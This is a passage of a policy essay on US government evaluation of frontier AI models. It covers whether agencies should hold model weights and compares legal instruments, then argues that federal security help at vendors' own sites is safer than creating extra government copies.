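The Commerce Department already tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under an earlier name, and with Microsoft, Google and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal.

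The agreements are voluntary, and it isn't public whether testing under them ever requires a company to hand over its weights. The 2024 agreements provided for "access to major new models", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Insurance Journal reports that developers frequently "hand over" versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Either phrase could mean transferring files or giving access through an account on the developer's own service.

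Most tests require only an account, because the tester gives the model questions or tasks and studies its answers. Some research requires more access, for example to retrain the model and see whether dangerous behaviour returns, or to examine its internal calculations. A developer can provide this access through a special interface or in its own building, without handing over the weights. If CAISI receives weights for a version with reduced safeguards, it needs to guard them especially well, because a thief would have fewer protections to remove.

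Classified tests make a transfer of weights more likely. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, with the NSA's director deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA wouldn't want to type secret test questions into a company's public service. It could instead use a copy of the model in a classified cloud, as the government already does with Claude Gov. The testers would then have only an account, but a copy of the weights would still have to be in a classified facility.

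The same order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for early testing. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property would govern that access. These rules would be useful if the government received weights, but the order doesn't mention weights or what happens to any files after the 30 days. It rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

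*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner considers it a de facto licensing system despite its voluntary label, and lists among the unknowns which models it covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies can still share models with foreign governments. Outsiders don't know whether these companies have to deliver weights, though the companies themselves may.

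The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about AI models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The risk remains even if developers keep their weights, because testers may ask about a model's architecture and training data. An agency that also held the weights of every unreleased frontier model would be a much more attractive target.

The table compares the main instruments.

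| Instrument | Whom it binds | Names weights? | Reaches copies held for the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act | The Defense Department, and its contractors once the rules are in their contracts | Yes | Yes, mainly those that contractors store or host |
| Section 6601 of the same act | The NSA, which must write guidance | No | Only if the host chooses to follow the guidance |
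| June 2026 memorandum | National security agencies | No | Yes, through baseline security practices |
| Genesis Mission order | The Energy Department | No | Yes, any on the science platform |
| June 2026 order on testing | Federal agencies; developers can decline to take part | No | Yes, if testers receive any |
| September 2026 accord | Nobody, legally | Not in Mascellino's account | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | Nobody unless it passes | Yes | Yes, but it requires only reports of theft |

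### Whether the government should be the protector

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Their article, published on Just Security on 30 November, makes eight proposals for federal action to protect the companies. A good economic argument supports these proposals. If a foreign state steals a model that can find weaknesses in banks and power stations, the company loses some revenue, but everyone else bears much of the harm. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

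The government also has resources that a company can't buy. Its intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign service's plan to steal weights before the attack begins. Its investigators can check applicants against records that private employers can't see, which would help with one of the main problems in the draft SL5 standard. It has long experience protecting buildings from spies and armed intruders. RAND thought companies would probably need such help to reach SL5.

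Vendors have reasons to be wary of this help. Vetting designed for state secrets could exclude many foreign researchers, whom American AI companies employ in large numbers. Help can also come with conditions, and the memorandum that offers it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. After the Anthropic dispute, a company might reasonably hesitate to let the Defense Department vet its staff and guard its buildings while negotiating over what its model may do.

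The argument for keeping fewer copies is that each one gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A vendor that keeps control of the weights can also inspect the machines that hold them, which it often can't do in a government building. The government has also made serious mistakes. Senior defense officials said they didn't know that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain their department's cloud.

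But the government doesn't need custody of the weights to protect them. Suppose that a vendor has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and that federal intelligence, vetting and guards would cut this to 2 per cent. If the vendor then gives a copy to a government host with a 3 per cent chance of losing it, and the risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent

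These figures are invented, but they show that one extra copy could cancel almost all the benefit of the help. A second government host of the same quality would raise the chance to 7.8 per cent, which is higher than if the vendor had received no help and delivered no copies.

The government's best reply is that some of its work requires a local copy. A classified network can't send secrets to a vendor's public service, and a commander can't depend on a company that might withdraw its model during a war. A government copy may also be better guarded than the vendor's own. These reasons justify some government copies, but they don't make the vendor's copy any safer, since a thief can still target the weaker site.

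Vendors can argue that they have the most to lose commercially and know their own systems best. That is a good reason to give them a say in how a host stores their weights, but a much weaker one for leaving them to defend against foreign intelligence agencies alone, particularly since a supplier can expose even a careful company. Anthropic was exposed this way when contractors obtained a key to its restricted Mythos model.

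On balance, federal help at the vendors' own sites has the stronger case, because it can reduce the risk without creating another copy of the weights. Agencies should ask for weights only when they can't do the work through a service or a classified cloud that already has the model. The Defense Department could use its Section 1513 rules to limit who may copy the weights and to require the host to tell the vendor promptly about a theft and delete the files when the contract ends. It could apply the same rules to its own servers through internal policy, but the Energy Department would have to adopt them separately for Los Alamos and the science platform.
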